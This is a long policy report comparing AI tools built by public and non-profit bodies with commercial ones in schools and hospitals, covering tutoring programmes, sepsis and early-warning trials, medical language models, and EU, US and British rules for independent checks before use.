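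The contracts, worth about £2.4 million before tax, give England a quality standard and a group of firms that understand it, but no finished tutors. According to the *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), each supplier keeps the intellectual property in its prototype. The government owns the standard, which suppliers and schools work out together, and will share it and other findings with rival firms in an online reading room. Schools that want the finished tutors will have to buy them separately. England can run and repair Aila itself, but it will not be able to do that with these tutors. If a supplier raises its price or drops its product, the government will still have the standard but will have to look for new suppliers.

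One Pioneer already has trial results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a Google model on Eedi's maths platform with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Expert human tutors read each message the model drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% of the messages with at most one or two characters changed, and the pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The results are encouraging, but the companies tested their own product, and no scheme for 450,000 pupils could afford to have a tutor check every message.

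*Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that professional tutors have asked the government to consult them before the tools reach schools, because they worry the tools will lack human oversight. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises the education researcher Ben Williamson's objection that a national standard treats AI tutoring as settled before the public has debated it. The programme lost one of its two parent departments in September 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT. Kenney could not establish who would run it next. The Pioneers have not yet reported any results for pupils.

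### "Ed" and the Korean textbooks

The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, commissioned a chatbot from a company that later failed. It hired the company, AllHere, in June 2023 to build Ed, a chatbot for academic and mental health support (AI Incident Database). AllHere had started out sending automated text messages about absenteeism. Ed launched in March 2024, and the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promised that it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before" (Education Week, 2024).

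On 14 June AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave for lack of money. The district switched Ed off soon afterwards, after paying about half of a contract worth up to $6 million (Los Angeles Times (2024)). A whistleblower had also warned about how the company handled pupils' data. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September, and two months later prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud (Education Week (2026)). The district maintained that it had achieved its goal of developing the product. In September 2026 the district barred pupils from using generative AI for the school year (Blume (2026), *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

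A district could have guarded against much of this by checking the company's accounts, paying in stages and requiring a handover plan. Hart and colleagues' theory of contracts concerns a contractor that cuts quality to keep more of the price, but AllHere ran out of money, and a contract gives little protection against that.

South Korea's project was far bigger, and the government was responsible for its main faults. In June 2023 the education ministry announced AI textbooks that would adapt to each pupil, starting in 2025 with mathematics, English, information technology and Korean for special education. Private publishers would write them, the ministry would certify them, and schools would have to use them. Preparations cost the state 1.41 trillion won (about $0.9 billion) between 2023 and 2025, according to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*. The publishers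 say they invested another 800 billion won.

South Korea's state auditors later found that the ministry had skipped the pilot phase, done too little to check whether the books suited classrooms, and issued certification notices before it had set the technical standards. The ministry backed down and let schools choose whether to use the books, and adoption stalled between 30% and 40%. Even in schools that adopted them, an average of 60% of pupils never logged in between March and May 2025, and only 8.1% used them on ten or more days.

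Party politics made things worse. The books were a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law in December 2024 and later lost office. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 98% of schools in conservative Daegu used them in at least one subject, compared with 8% in liberal Sejong. In August 2025 the National Assembly stripped the books of their legal status as textbooks (Asia News Network, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, 2025). More than ten publishers sued the ministry in June 2026 for around 200 billion won, arguing that they had invested because of the government's assurances. Lee Bohm, a former adviser to Seoul's education office quoted by Scroll, thinks the ministry should have tried the software in homework first.

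### What ownership explains

Aila benefits from public ownership because it doesn't depend on a start-up staying solvent and outsiders can read its code. But the Korean failure had little to do with who wrote the software. A ministry with its own programmers could also have skipped the pilot and certified products against standards that didn't exist. The Korean ministry was promoting the textbooks while approving them, which gave it a reason to rush both.

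Public or non-profit ownership didn't get people to use the products either. Teachers made little use of a free public planner and pupils made little use of a charity's tutor, much as Korean pupils ignored their publishers' textbooks. Pupils used Rori regularly because its owner also ran the schools and set aside time for it. A company might do as well if a school agreed to set aside the time.

The results seem to have depended more on who measured them. Oak's own estimate of the time Aila saved was more than four times NFER's. The study that found the largest learning gain, for Rori, had a co-author employed by Rori's maker, while outside researchers found the smallest, for Khanmigo. The products and pupils differ too much for this to be a fair test of bias, but a school should discount any builder's own figures, including a charity's.

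No trial has directly compared a public body's product with a company's among the same users. The Aila trial comes closest, since teachers in the control group could use commercial chatbots, and Aila still saved time. But Aila also runs on a commercial model, so the trial is better evidence about Oak's lessons and design than about public ownership.

The trials also provide very little evidence about harm. They measured hours, materials and maths scores, and none was large enough to show how often a product mishandles a pupil in distress. Aila is the best evidence that a public body can build AI for schools, but it is also the least dangerous of these products, because a teacher reads everything before a child does. England has turned to companies for the riskier products that talk directly to 14-year-olds.

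## What have public and non-profit bodies built for medicine, and did it work?

The medical tools from non-commercial builders are riskier than lesson-planning tools. University hospitals, most of which are public or non-profit, have built systems that warn staff when a patient may be close to dying. Universities have also released medical language models, and a network of clinics in Kenya has built an assistant on a language model it rents. The evidence is strongest for the hospital warning systems.

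### How a hospital builds a model from its own records

Researchers at Columbia University, Mass General Brigham in Boston and other institutions built CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital wards, from electronic records that show hour by hour what happened to past patients. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it using 217,166 hospital stays from two health systems.

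They first chose events that show a patient is getting worse: cardiac arrest, a call to the emergency team, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a move to intensive care, or death. They then trained the software to predict, from 24 hours of a patient's record, whether one of these events would follow in the next 24 hours. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

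Most warning systems rely on blood pressure, laboratory results and similar readings, which often change late in a patient's decline. CONCERN uses nurses' charting instead. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks more often and writes more notes than hospital policy requires, sometimes before the readings change. The system turns that pattern into a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name and updates it every hour.

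A model trained this way learns a hospital's habits along with its patients' illnesses. If doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, the software may learn to treat the order as a sign of sepsis and warn them about patients they are already worried about. The sepsis model sold by the records company Epic had this fault, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. In a hospital that gives everyone the test, an order for it doesn't indicate sepsis.

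CONCERN is designed to rely on nurses' charting habits, so it could do badly where nurses chart differently. Its makers therefore trained it at one health system and tested it at the other, which is called *external validation*. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a further study tested the same approach on records from 208 American hospitals and found that it still predicted which patients would get worse. Two of CONCERN's creators co-wrote that study.

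### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti and colleagues also tested whether using the score prevented deaths, in a trial that lasted a year at each health system between October 2020 and October 2022. They randomly chose 37 of 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals to display the score. Staff in the other units didn't see it, and every unit kept its existing rules for responding to a worsening patient. The trial excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025.

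| First event during the stay | CONCERN units (33,024 stays) | Other units (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 36% lower (22% to 47% lower) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower (1% to 14% lower) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher (9% to 43% higher) |

The raw counts overstate CONCERN's benefit because the comparison group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine. The adjusted figures account for this difference. Patients in CONCERN units also went home sooner, after 6.6 days on average instead of 7.2. The two groups had no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

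If CONCERN saves lives, it probably does so by getting patients to intensive care earlier. But the analysis followed each patient only until the first event, so a patient who was unexpectedly moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Because CONCERN led to more transfers, its death count could be lower even if it saved nobody.

A later analysis by the same team makes this less worrying. Among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from CONCERN wards were less likely to die in hospital than those from other wards. That could still be because CONCERN prompted staff to transfer people who were less ill. A count of all deaths in each group, whatever happened to the patients first, would be more convincing. A cut of a third is also very large for a coloured icon, so the result needs repeating in other hospitals.

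### A sepsis alert that became a company's product

Johns Hopkins University built its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. MedTech Dive reports that the researchers ran it in the background, then switched it on for staff, in two academic and three community hospitals between 2018 and 2020. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised 31,591 alerts. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, so most of those were false alarms, though similar alert rules at other hospitals had been right less than 20% of the time.

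The study of patient outcomes covered 6,877 people with sepsis. Where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, or 18.7% lower in relative terms. However, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. A ward with enough nurses to open an alert promptly probably also gives antibiotics promptly, with or without the software. The CONCERN trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned the tool to wards.

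Johns Hopkins spun TREWS out into Bayesian Health, a company founded by Suchi Saria, who did the research at the university. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in May that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, the first of its kind to run continuously on every hospital patient. The company says that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time, which implies a stronger causal claim than the TREWS study supports. A health system with 23 hospitals has invested in the company, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*.

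The spin-off complicates the proposal that non-profits should build safety-critical AI. A non-profit university invented the tool, but a company now maintains it, sells it and decides what goes into the next version. A hospital that chose the tool for its academic origin would be dealing with an owner with ordinary commercial motives. Researchers who may later own shares in a company that sells their invention also have a financial interest in studies showing that it works.

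Yet the company, unlike the university, got the tool cleared by an outside regulator, about eight years after the first hospital tests, and made it available to hospitals with no research department. Clearance also made the tool a candidate for an extra Medicare payment to hospitals that use it.

A university can license its model to a company without giving up its own use of it. Duke University put its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, into its main emergency department in November 2018 and into two others in June 2019. It licensed the model to a company called Cohere Med, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, while its own hospitals also used it. A public funder could require this arrangement and add conditions such as free use in public hospitals and yearly publication of results.

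### What Switzerland has built, and what its hospitals can run

Public health services generally buy their AI, as Germany does when it chooses between competing triage products for its on-call line. Switzerland is unusual because its public institutions have built both a base model, Apertus, and medical versions of it.

EPFL released its first medical language models, Meditron, in 2023. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) advised against using them in medicine without further testing, including randomised trials in real practice. Their 2026 successor, MeditronFO, gave Apertus its medical training. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked four clinicians to rewrite the instructions that generated MeditronFO's training questions. The clinicians objected, for example, to a rule against "outdated" treatments, since an older drug may be the right choice where a newer one isn't available.

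The training answers were checked less thoroughly. One clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version and rejected about one in six. The team changed its methods, but two AI reviewers still found fault with roughly a tenth of a sample from the final set, and those reviewers had caught only three of six known factual errors. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had AI judges compare models' answers to difficult cases written by clinicians. The medical version of Apertus won only 36% of its comparisons with Google's MedGemma, while Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 won 57% after the same training. The medical data therefore seem good enough to compete, and the weaker public base model holds the Swiss version back.

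Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) reports that 241 clinicians wrote more than 3,700 realistic cases and gave over 12,500 ratings, which the developers used to adjust a Meditron model with 70 billion parameters. The hospital describes the resulting model as comparable to leading commercial systems.

The hospital's own computers were much less powerful. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested six open models there on French-language records, which the hospital could not send to an outside company. The server had three graphics chips, all about ten years old, so the researchers considered only models with up to 24 billion parameters. The model that the hospital's clinicians had helped to adjust was larger than that.

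Some of the models could find a planted fact, the colour of a dinosaur called Jackson, in a long discharge letter almost every time. The models did badly on nearly all the harder tasks. The best scored 0.34 at finding names, dates and other identifying details, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. An older, smaller kind of model trained only for that task scored 0.94. A Meditron model was the worst translator, and clinicians found invented content in 55% of its translations. Doctors rated the models' suggestions for diagnosis and treatment between unsatisfactory and neutral.

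None of the Meditron models has yet been shown to help patients. EPFL is preparing trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to record whether doctors follow the models' advice and what happens to their patients. So far, the hospital-built tools that work best are trained on a hospital's own records for a single task.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, rented its AI model instead of building one. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries.

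Penda built its assistant, AI Consult, in stages. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an early system of fixed decision trees, which could not handle the range of patients. The first version with a language model gave advice only when a clinician asked, and Penda audited 100 random cases before going further. The current version reads the notes as the clinician types them and warns when something looks wrong.

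OpenAI and Penda worked together on the first large study of AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The study covered about 40,000 visits. iAfrica reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, judged from what clinicians wrote in the records. The study did not show that patients recovered better, and both sponsors had an interest in the tool's success.

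Outsiders had a larger role in the randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Its leaders came from a Kenyan research programme and the University of Birmingham, although Penda's staff were among the authors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days.

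Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. But the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The likely range is from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so any benefit is small.

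Reviewers who read 2,000 records found that the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were about 70% higher in the AI group, as were the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Correct use of antibiotics for fever didn't improve. The model cost four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The effect may have been small partly because clinicians often set the advice aside. In 1,000 cases where the tool had issued its most serious warning, the reviewers rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of the cases, and the reviewers thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool had less to correct than it might in a poorer clinic.

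Reviewers blamed no harm in the trial on the software, but the trial can't rule out rare harms. Only six patients died, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom bad advice would be most dangerous. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with leading her to an infant's heart defect. Such benefits may be real but too rare for a trial of this size to measure.

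### Why the tools stay where their makers are

CONCERN's approach worked on records from 208 hospitals, so the statistics are probably not the main obstacle to its spread. A warning system needs a constant feed of records from each hospital that uses it, and someone has to build and monitor that connection. Duke's newer system for predicting when patients will get worse collects new data every 20 minutes. Duke checked it on live patients throughout 2024 and introduced it in May 2025. According to DIHI, it was still expanding within Duke's own hospitals in April 2026. Another health system would have to repeat much of that work.

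CONCERN also needs work after its launch. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it depends on nurses' decisions. If a hospital shortens its charting forms, or lets a note-taking tool fill them in, the pattern CONCERN learned may disappear while its icon stays green. A university team can notice this in its own hospital because its members work there.

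Supplying other hospitals also brings legal risk. Someone has to investigate when an alert fails to warn staff that a patient is dying, and may have to pay damages if a court blames the software. A hospital that uses its own tool is already responsible for the care it gives, and the European Union's legal exemption for hospital-made devices doesn't cover supplying them to others. Meditron's makers limit their legal risk by publishing the models with a warning against clinical use, which leaves the testing and the risk to any hospital that wants to use them in patient care.

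The other difficulty is that research grants end. The American government's nursing research institute paid for CONCERN's development and trial, and a second grant, for a study in five health systems, runs until January 2027. The American Nurses Foundation, a charity, paid for a toolkit to help other hospitals install CONCERN, under a grant that ran to January 2025. These grants don't permanently fund engineers to respond when the alerts stop working. Other hospitals also can't simply copy the system, because the team treats the algorithm as intellectual property and doesn't share it.

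Hopkins solved the funding problem by creating a company that charges for the tool. A health service could instead pay a university team an annual fee to keep a tool working in all its hospitals. Most of that fee would pay for staff. Even with a rented commercial model, the computing for AI Consult cost only four cents per patient.

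## Does the law require an independent check before use?

The European Union, the United States and Great Britain all require an outside assessment of some medical AI before sale. As of December 2026, none of them requires one for classroom AI, and they require much less of a hospital that uses only tools it has made itself. Johns Hopkins tried its sepsis alert on patients years before the FDA cleared it.

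In all three places, the rules for medical devices depend on the intended use. Software that its maker offers for diagnosing or treating patients is a medical device, while software offered as general information usually isn't, even if both run on the same base model. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Regulators can look beyond such a statement to the company's advertising, but the statement can keep a chatbot used by millions outside the checks that a hospital's triage software must pass.

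### Medical AI in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate before sale from a *notified body*, a private or public organisation that an EU government has authorised to assess products. Such software starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All devices in these three classes need a certificate, while makers of software in class I, the lowest class, declare for themselves that it meets the rules.

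The notified body audits the maker's quality system (how the company writes, tests and corrects its software) and reads the product's technical file. For class IIa, it has to read the files for only a sample of the maker's products, including at least one from each category. For class III, it reads them all. The file must include a clinical evaluation, which can draw on the maker's own studies, published research or data from an equivalent device. Few software makers have to run a randomised trial. A certificate therefore normally means that an outsider found the maker's evidence adequate, and seldom that anyone outside the company ran the software on new patients.

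Some older software hasn't had even that review. Makers who sold it as class I under the previous rules can keep selling it until the end of 2028, as long as they applied to a notified body in time and don't change the product significantly.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI medical devices. It classes such a device as *high-risk* if a notified body must assess it. The maker must then document the training data, build in automatic logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. The notified body checks these requirements along with the others. Amendments in 2026 postponed this part of the Act by a year, to 2 August 2028.

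The outside check may cover less software before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices, which would move some software down to class I, according to *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Makers of that software would then assess it themselves.

### Hospitals that make their own tools

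The Medical Device Regulation exempts *health institutions*, organisations whose main purpose is to care for patients or promote public health, from most of its requirements when they make a device for their own use. A hospital that relies on this exemption needs no notified body, but it has to meet several conditions:

- It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
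- It must make and use the device under a quality management system.
- It must explain in its records why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs as well.
- It must publish a declaration that the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, with reasons for any it doesn't fully meet.
- It must review its experience with the device and correct faults.

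National authorities can ask for the records and inspect the hospital, but no outsider has to look at anything before the first patient.

EU law gives an advantage to builders who also use what they build, regardless of ownership. A for-profit hospital qualifies, but a charity that only writes software does not, nor does a university department that treats no patients. The theory is that a hospital sees the results of its own mistakes.

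The ban on transfers is much of the reason such tools stay in the hospitals that made them. Two hospitals under separate legal ownership could each build a warning system like CONCERN, but neither could give its version to the other without becoming a manufacturer. The condition about equivalent products also gets harder to meet as the market grows. Once a company sells a good sepsis alert, a hospital has to justify keeping its own, even if the hospital's came first. Anyone who wants public hospitals to build more AI would have to change that rule or pay for the certificates.

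The exemption dates from 2017 and suits a hospital that trains a model on its own records. It is harder to apply when a hospital writes the instructions and a company runs the model, as with Penda's AI Consult. It is unclear whether such a hospital has made the device, and whether it is still the same device after the company updates the model.

A tool that needs no notified body also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices. Emergency triage systems are still high-risk because the Act lists them separately. From December 2027, a hospital that builds its own emergency triage system will have to meet the Act's requirements, but it will assess its own compliance.

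### Classroom AI in the European Union

The AI Act also lists four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Evaluating what students have learned includes using the results to steer their learning. A tutor that scores answers to choose the next exercise is therefore probably high-risk, while one that only explains fractions on request may not be.

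Software that scans pupils' messages for signs of self-harm doesn't match any of the four uses, although its failures can do more harm than a wrong mark. The Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But it defines these as systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the ban doesn't cover a scanner that reads text.

For the listed uses, the *provider* does the checking. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. It compares its quality system and technical documents with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database. A provider can also decide that its product poses no significant risk and so falls outside the category, unless the product profiles individuals. No outsider examines either decision before the product is used, though national authorities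 can investigate later.

EU legislators chose self-assessment for classroom AI because professional certifiers had experience with the safety of physical products but little with software for schools. They described self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can later require checks by notified bodies without a new law. An independent check of classroom AI would therefore be easier to introduce in the EU than in the other two jurisdictions, though finding organisations able to do it would be harder than changing the rules.

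Even the self-assessment isn't compulsory yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A ministry that builds a marking tool has the same duties as a company, even if the tool is free. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on people's rights before first use. But each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a ministry may face a weaker penalty than a company for the same breach.

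### The FDA's three routes

In the United States the regulator does the reviewing itself, and a medical device can reach the market in one of three ways:

- With a *510(k) clearance*, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*. The great majority of AI devices take this route.
- The *De Novo* route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA weighs the benefits and risks directly, and a device that succeeds can become the predicate for later ones.
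- *Premarket approval* is for the riskiest devices, and the maker usually has to supply clinical trials.

The evidence in a 510(k) for an image-reading device is typically an accuracy test. The maker runs the software on stored scans with known diagnoses and reports how many cases it found and how many false alarms it raised. The maker doesn't have to show that patients do better when radiologists use the device.

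Few makers go on to show this voluntarily. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) searched a trials register and the medical literature for studies of each AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
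| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the studies, 62% were observational, with small groups of similar patients. The search probably missed some evidence, because a trial that a maker never registered, or ran under an earlier product name, is hard to match to a device. Some entries are also updates of older devices, and nobody expects a trial of death rates for software that measures the size of a heart chamber. But even if ten times as many devices had evidence on outcomes as the search found, about 98% would still have none.

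CONCERN, built by non-profit institutions, has gone through a large randomised trial that measured deaths. FDA clearance is therefore separate from good evidence. Lunde attributes the gap between them to the reliance on predicates (similar devices already cleared), weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. Lunde adds that other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so poorly tested devices can spread to places with fewer safeguards.

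### Software the FDA does not review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the FDA's control. Under the Act, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. It must make recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the reasons for those recommendations independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

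The maker decides whether its product meets these conditions, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on them. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Alerts for emergencies such as sepsis still count as devices, since a clinician has no time to review the reasons behind them.

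The change matters most for assistants built on language models. A tool like AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes, could plausibly reach American clinics with no outside check. The exemption relies on the clinician to spot unsafe advice, but a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

Advice to patients isn't exempt, so a company that sells a chatbot to diagnose the public needs FDA authorisation. It is much less clear whether a chatbot needs authorisation if its maker disclaims diagnosis. US and UK officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in October, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

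No federal agency examines an AI tutor or distress detector before schools use it, so states and school districts decide whether to allow it. The Los Angeles school district could therefore launch Ed in 2024 and bar pupils from generative AI two years later on its own authority.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic hospitals

American law has no clear equivalent of the EU's exemption for hospitals. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice don't have to register with the FDA, but Congress didn't write that rule with a hospital group's software in mind. In practice the FDA has concentrated on products that companies sell. A federal court in Texas ruled in March 2025 that the FDA couldn't regulate laboratories' in-house tests as devices, and a hospital could try a similar argument for its own software.

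Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion piece that Congress should create a specific set of rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the law should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* quotes three experts who support the plan.

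The choice today is between an FDA process designed for commercial products and, in effect, no process. There are good reasons for a middle course. A hospital's model may need retraining whenever local practice changes, a research grant seldom covers a full FDA submission, and the model's makers are on hand to notice when it fails.

The first argument against lighter rules for tools that hospitals build themselves is that a missed sepsis is equally dangerous to the patient whoever wrote the software. When a hospital builds a tool, decides to use it and judges the results, nobody outside checks its judgment, and its researchers may be hoping to found a company. Developers could use the lighter rules to collect evidence more easily before a commercial launch. Companies would complain that they face a stricter standard for the same product. Community hospitals would gain nothing, because they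 have no data scientists to build tools.

Another problem is that a rule for "academic" models would reach well beyond teaching wards, because many American academic centres own networks of ordinary hospitals. Johns Hopkins, for example, tested its alert at community hospitals too.

These objections apply mostly to exempting academic hospitals from outside scrutiny, and much less to giving them a different form of it. Congress could require that an outside panel review the evidence before a tool is used, that results be published every year, and that the tool undergo full FDA review as soon as it passes to another owner. Without the outside panel, Gottlieb's regime would be much like the European exemption, under which hospitals must meet standards but nobody checks beforehand that they do.

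### Great Britain's borrowed checks

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 rules based on EU directives that the EU has since replaced. Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. Under the British rules, medical software generally falls in class I, so its maker can declare that it complies without an independent check. A symptom checker that needs a notified body's certificate in Germany may need only registration in Britain. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's finding that many makers of AI devices declare them class I, which leaves regulators with little understanding of the risks.

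In practice, British patients often benefit from the European check. Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark until 2028 or 2030, depending on the type. The law firm Reed Smith reports that most manufacturers have stayed with that mark, partly because there are too few Approved Bodies to certify products under the British one. This protects people only where a maker also wants to sell in Europe, and it would protect them less if the EU moved more software into class I.

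The government published draft regulations in May 2026. They would keep most medical software in class I, Latham & Watkins report, but would ban misleading claims about what a device does. Makers could also agree a plan for future updates with an Approved Body and carry out those updates without a full new assessment. From 2028, devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia would have a faster route into Britain, and only those of moderate or higher risk would need an Approved Body's certificate. Britain would then rely on American clearances, few of which come with evidence about patients' outcomes. The government expected to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027.

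A British hospital trust that makes software and uses it only on its own patients doesn't put it on the market, so the device rules mostly don't apply. In England the trust still has to follow NHS clinical safety standards, which require a qualified clinician to sign off a record of the software's hazards and how staff will control them. That clinician usually works for the trust, so the check is careful but not independent.

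### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA's AI Airlock, which began in spring 2024, is a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which a regulator and developers try out rules on real products. Taking part does not give a product permission to be sold. The first two phases had 11 participants (MHRA, *AI Airlock*). For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, the MHRA chose seven of the 51 developers that applied (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

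One of the seven was TORTUS, which records consultations and writes them up. British rules don't treat software that only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters as a medical device, so the Airlock looked for the point at which such a tool starts to influence diagnosis. The MHRA found that products built on language models can take on functions beyond their intended purpose unless active safeguards prevent it. A note-taking tool could therefore start behaving like a medical device without its maker intending it to. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, has begun looking at these tools in hospitals (HSSIB, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*, 2026).

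The Airlock also found that people tend to check a system's output less closely once it has been accurate for a while. This is a problem for any law that counts a human reviewer as a safeguard. The American exemption for decision support, for example, relies on a clinician's independent judgement, which may be weakest when a generally reliable tool makes a rare mistake. The MHRA recommends monitoring human oversight throughout a product's life.

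NHS England, a public builder, also took part in the Airlock. It brought a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital, and the Airlock examined how to monitor the tool through the health service's data platform. This shows that a public body will submit its software to outside questioning. But the MHRA is an agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, which pays for the Airlock and is responsible for the NHS in England. Academics, Approved Bodies and other outsiders take part, but the regulator and the builder answer to the same ministers.

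### L-plates for medical AI

The National Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. The best known is *staged authorisation*, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits, which the MHRA would relax as evidence of safety accumulated. The first hospitals would have to show that they were ready for AI.

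Checks before sale can't detect rare harms, and staged authorisation addresses this weakness. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was far too small to measure such harms, and no maker will run a large enough trial before earning anything. Supervised use could supply enough patients while limiting how many people a bad product reaches.

A drawback of the scheme is that some patients will use the product before anyone knows how safe it is. The hospitals most ready for AI are likely to be large and well staffed, so success there may not predict what happens in a small clinic. Once hundreds of doctors depend on a tool, withdrawing it becomes hard, and a regulator under pressure to speed up adoption may prefer to widen the limits. The MHRA could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which results would end the permission. The scheme also doesn't suit a health chatbot that people use at home, because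 no hospital supervises it.

The Commission's other main proposals concern what happens after a product is in use:

- Makers and hospitals would monitor AI devices throughout their working life, and makers would report any decline in performance.
- The public could search for safety information on a particular device, including harmful incidents.
- The MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

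Lifelong monitoring needs staff to do it. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the charity that supplied much of the Commission's research, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills. The public search would also need figures on how often people use each device. Ten incidents in a thousand uses are far more worrying than ten in a million, so a list of incidents alone would make the most popular product look the most dangerous.

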